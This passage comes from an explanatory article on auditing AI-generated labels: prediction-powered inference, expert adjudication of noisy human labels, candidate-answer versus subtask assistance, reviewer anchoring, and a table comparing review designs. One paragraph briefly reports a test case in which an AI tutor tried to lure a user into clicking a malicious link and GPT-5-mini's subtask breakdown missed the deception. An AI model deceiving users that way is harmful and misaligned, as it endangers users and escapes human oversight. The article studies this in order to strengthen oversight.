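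The correction is essential. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the method on several real tasks, and in every one, an interval based only on the machine's predictions missed the true value. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, identify the method's original estimator with the older "difference estimator" from survey statistics.

Bad machine labels can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimate that multiplies the machine labels by a weight, λ. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the machine is biased, and a weight near zero gives the machine labels little influence. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the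 classical formulas when the machine labels are uninformative.

These methods assume that the human labels are correct. In the example, suppose people had seen the machine's labels and agreed with eight of the 12 "safe" labels it gave to unsafe answers. This anchoring would have made the estimate less accurate, at 8.3%, but the estimate would have looked more precise because its margin would have shrunk to 1.7 points.

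Song and colleagues also require that the labeled items represent the rest and that nobody trained the model on them. A team that tunes its AI judge on the 300 blind labels therefore needs fresh labels to correct it, because the judge will make fewer mistakes on the items it learned from. Some methods avoid the need for fresh labels by splitting the labeled items into parts and never using the same part to both train and correct a model.

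Machine labels alone don't help estimate the machine's error rate, because they don't indicate which labels are wrong. The project also needs information that correlates with errors, such as reviewers' rejections or a second model's disagreements.

### When the blind labels contain mistakes

Suppose the machine errs on 5% of items with two possible labels, and the final human labels are wrong on 2%, independently of the machine. The human labels will then differ from the machine's on 6.8% of items (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02). Relabeling more items would narrow the margin of error around 6.8% but would not bring the estimate of the machine's error rate closer to 5%.

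Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address this with three levels of labeling. A machine scores every item, two people label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample. Each item then gets the value

g + (m − g)/π + (a − m)/(πρ)

Here g is a prediction of the correct label from the machine's score and the item's other known features, m is a prediction that also uses the two human labels, and a is the expert's label. π is the item's chance of entering the human sample, and ρ is its chance of then going to the expert. The second term is zero for items that no person labeled, and the third is zero for items the expert did not see. Averaging the values over all items gives the share with a given label.

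In simulations with 50,000 items, treating the two people's combined vote as the truth gave 95% intervals that contained the true share only 43–82% of the time. Adding the expert's labels in this way raised the figure to 94–95%.

The method doesn't require the ordinary human labels to be unbiased or independent, so they could come from reviewers who see the machine's label. The expert's labels still have to be right, since any bias in them carries over to the result. Chew and Williams suggest having people label 10–20% of items and an expert adjudicate 10–25% of those, with more taken from the items where the human and machine labels disagree but always some from those where they agree. For 50,000 items, that means at least 5,000 human-labeled items and 500 adjudications.

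*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using several imperfect measurements when no reliable labels are available. Mistakes that all the measurements share would still be a concern.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

A small blind sample can measure the labeler's errors but leaves most of them in the dataset. To remove more, a project has to improve the checks on the other labels, perhaps by changing what reviewers see.

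*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared two kinds of help on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model split the question into subtasks and proposed answers. These people completed the subtasks where the model had low confidence, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

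| | Correct where the model was right (46 questions) | Correct where the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The candidate answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise when it was wrong was not significant. Subtasks avoided this imbalance, but neither of their effects was significant, so they added little benefit for the extra work.

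The researchers call the result for candidate answers overreliance. That is debatable, because on questions the model got wrong, people did no worse than they had without help. But they had little room to do worse, since they had answered fewer than one in five of those questions correctly on their own. In the larger study by Shi and colleagues, where people's unaided accuracy was about 36%, accuracy fell steeply with both candidate answers and subtasks.

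Subtasks can also fail to address the original question. In the smaller experiment, all 17 deception questions were answered incorrectly with subtasks. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. But on one factual dataset, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the person to answer. This is close to reviewing visible labels in smaller pieces. Large increases in completion time also often brought no gain in accuracy.

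### Reasons, breaks and better reviewers

A project could require a reason for each approval, so that approving takes as much effort as rejecting. At 15 seconds each, writing reasons for 9,550 approvals would add about 40 hours. None of the experiments described here tested this, and it may not work. Bainbridge's plant operators wrote down numbers without noticing them, and a reviewer could copy the labeler's rationale. It might work better to make reviewers quote the riskiest instruction in an answer and explain why it was acceptable, because they would then have to look for something like the petrol in the wasp nest example.

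Breaks are simple to arrange, though five minutes in every half hour takes up a sixth of paid time. The evidence for them comes mainly from tasks like watching a radar screen, which are a poor guide to label review. Rotating reviewers between labelers might also reduce complacency, since people in the flight simulator watched an automatic system more closely when its reliability varied. But reviewers would have to learn more guidelines, and neither breaks nor rotation stops a visible label from anchoring their judgment.

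Choosing reviewers by their measured catch rate is more promising, because people differ in how well they find rare targets. But a high score may be partly luck. If ten reviewers all truly catch 60% of errors and each gets 20 seeded errors, the best score will average about 76%. A project should retest its top scorers with new seeded errors before relying on them, and check their overcorrection rates too.

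### The designs compared

A project can combine several of these designs. For example, it could use answer-first review for its most important items, ordinary review for the rest, and a random blind sample to measure the errors that remain.

| Design | Cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-visible review | One quick judgment per item | Many experiments show people following wrong suggestions | Approval is weak evidence that a label is correct |
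| Label and rationale visible | Often faster than reading the evidence | Explanations often increase agreement with right and wrong answers alike | A good argument can support a wrong label |
| Evidence without a verdict | More reading time | No detectable harm on the model's errors; uncertain benefit | The evidence may omit what matters |
| Review of low-confidence items only | Low, since people see few items | Small gains in fact-checking | Confident errors never reach a person |
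| Subtasks | High, with more steps per item | Little benefit in one study, fewer corrections in another | The subtasks may leave out the real question |
| Answer-first review | A full judgment, then a possible revision | Less over-reliance in some experiments | Only the first answer is independent |
| Blind relabeling of every item | Highest, with adjudication on top | Less anchoring in breast screening; direct labeling evidence is limited | People and machines can share mistakes |
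| Random blind sample | About four hours for 300 items | Standard sampling theory | Most errors stay in the dataset |
| Two-phase sampling | A large ordinary check plus a blind sample | Decades of use in statistics | Mistakes in the blind labels distort the estimate |
| Seeded errors | Reviewing time, plus a steady supply of new seeds | Used in airports; improved some visual searches | The catch rate covers only the kinds of error planted |
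| Required reasons for approval | About 40 hours per 10,000 labels | No direct test | Reviewers can copy or invent reasons |
| Breaks and rotation | Paid time and extra training | Indirect, from monitoring tasks | The label still anchors reviewers |
| Selection by catch rate | Enough seeds to test each reviewer twice | Indirect, from visual search | Small tests reward luck |
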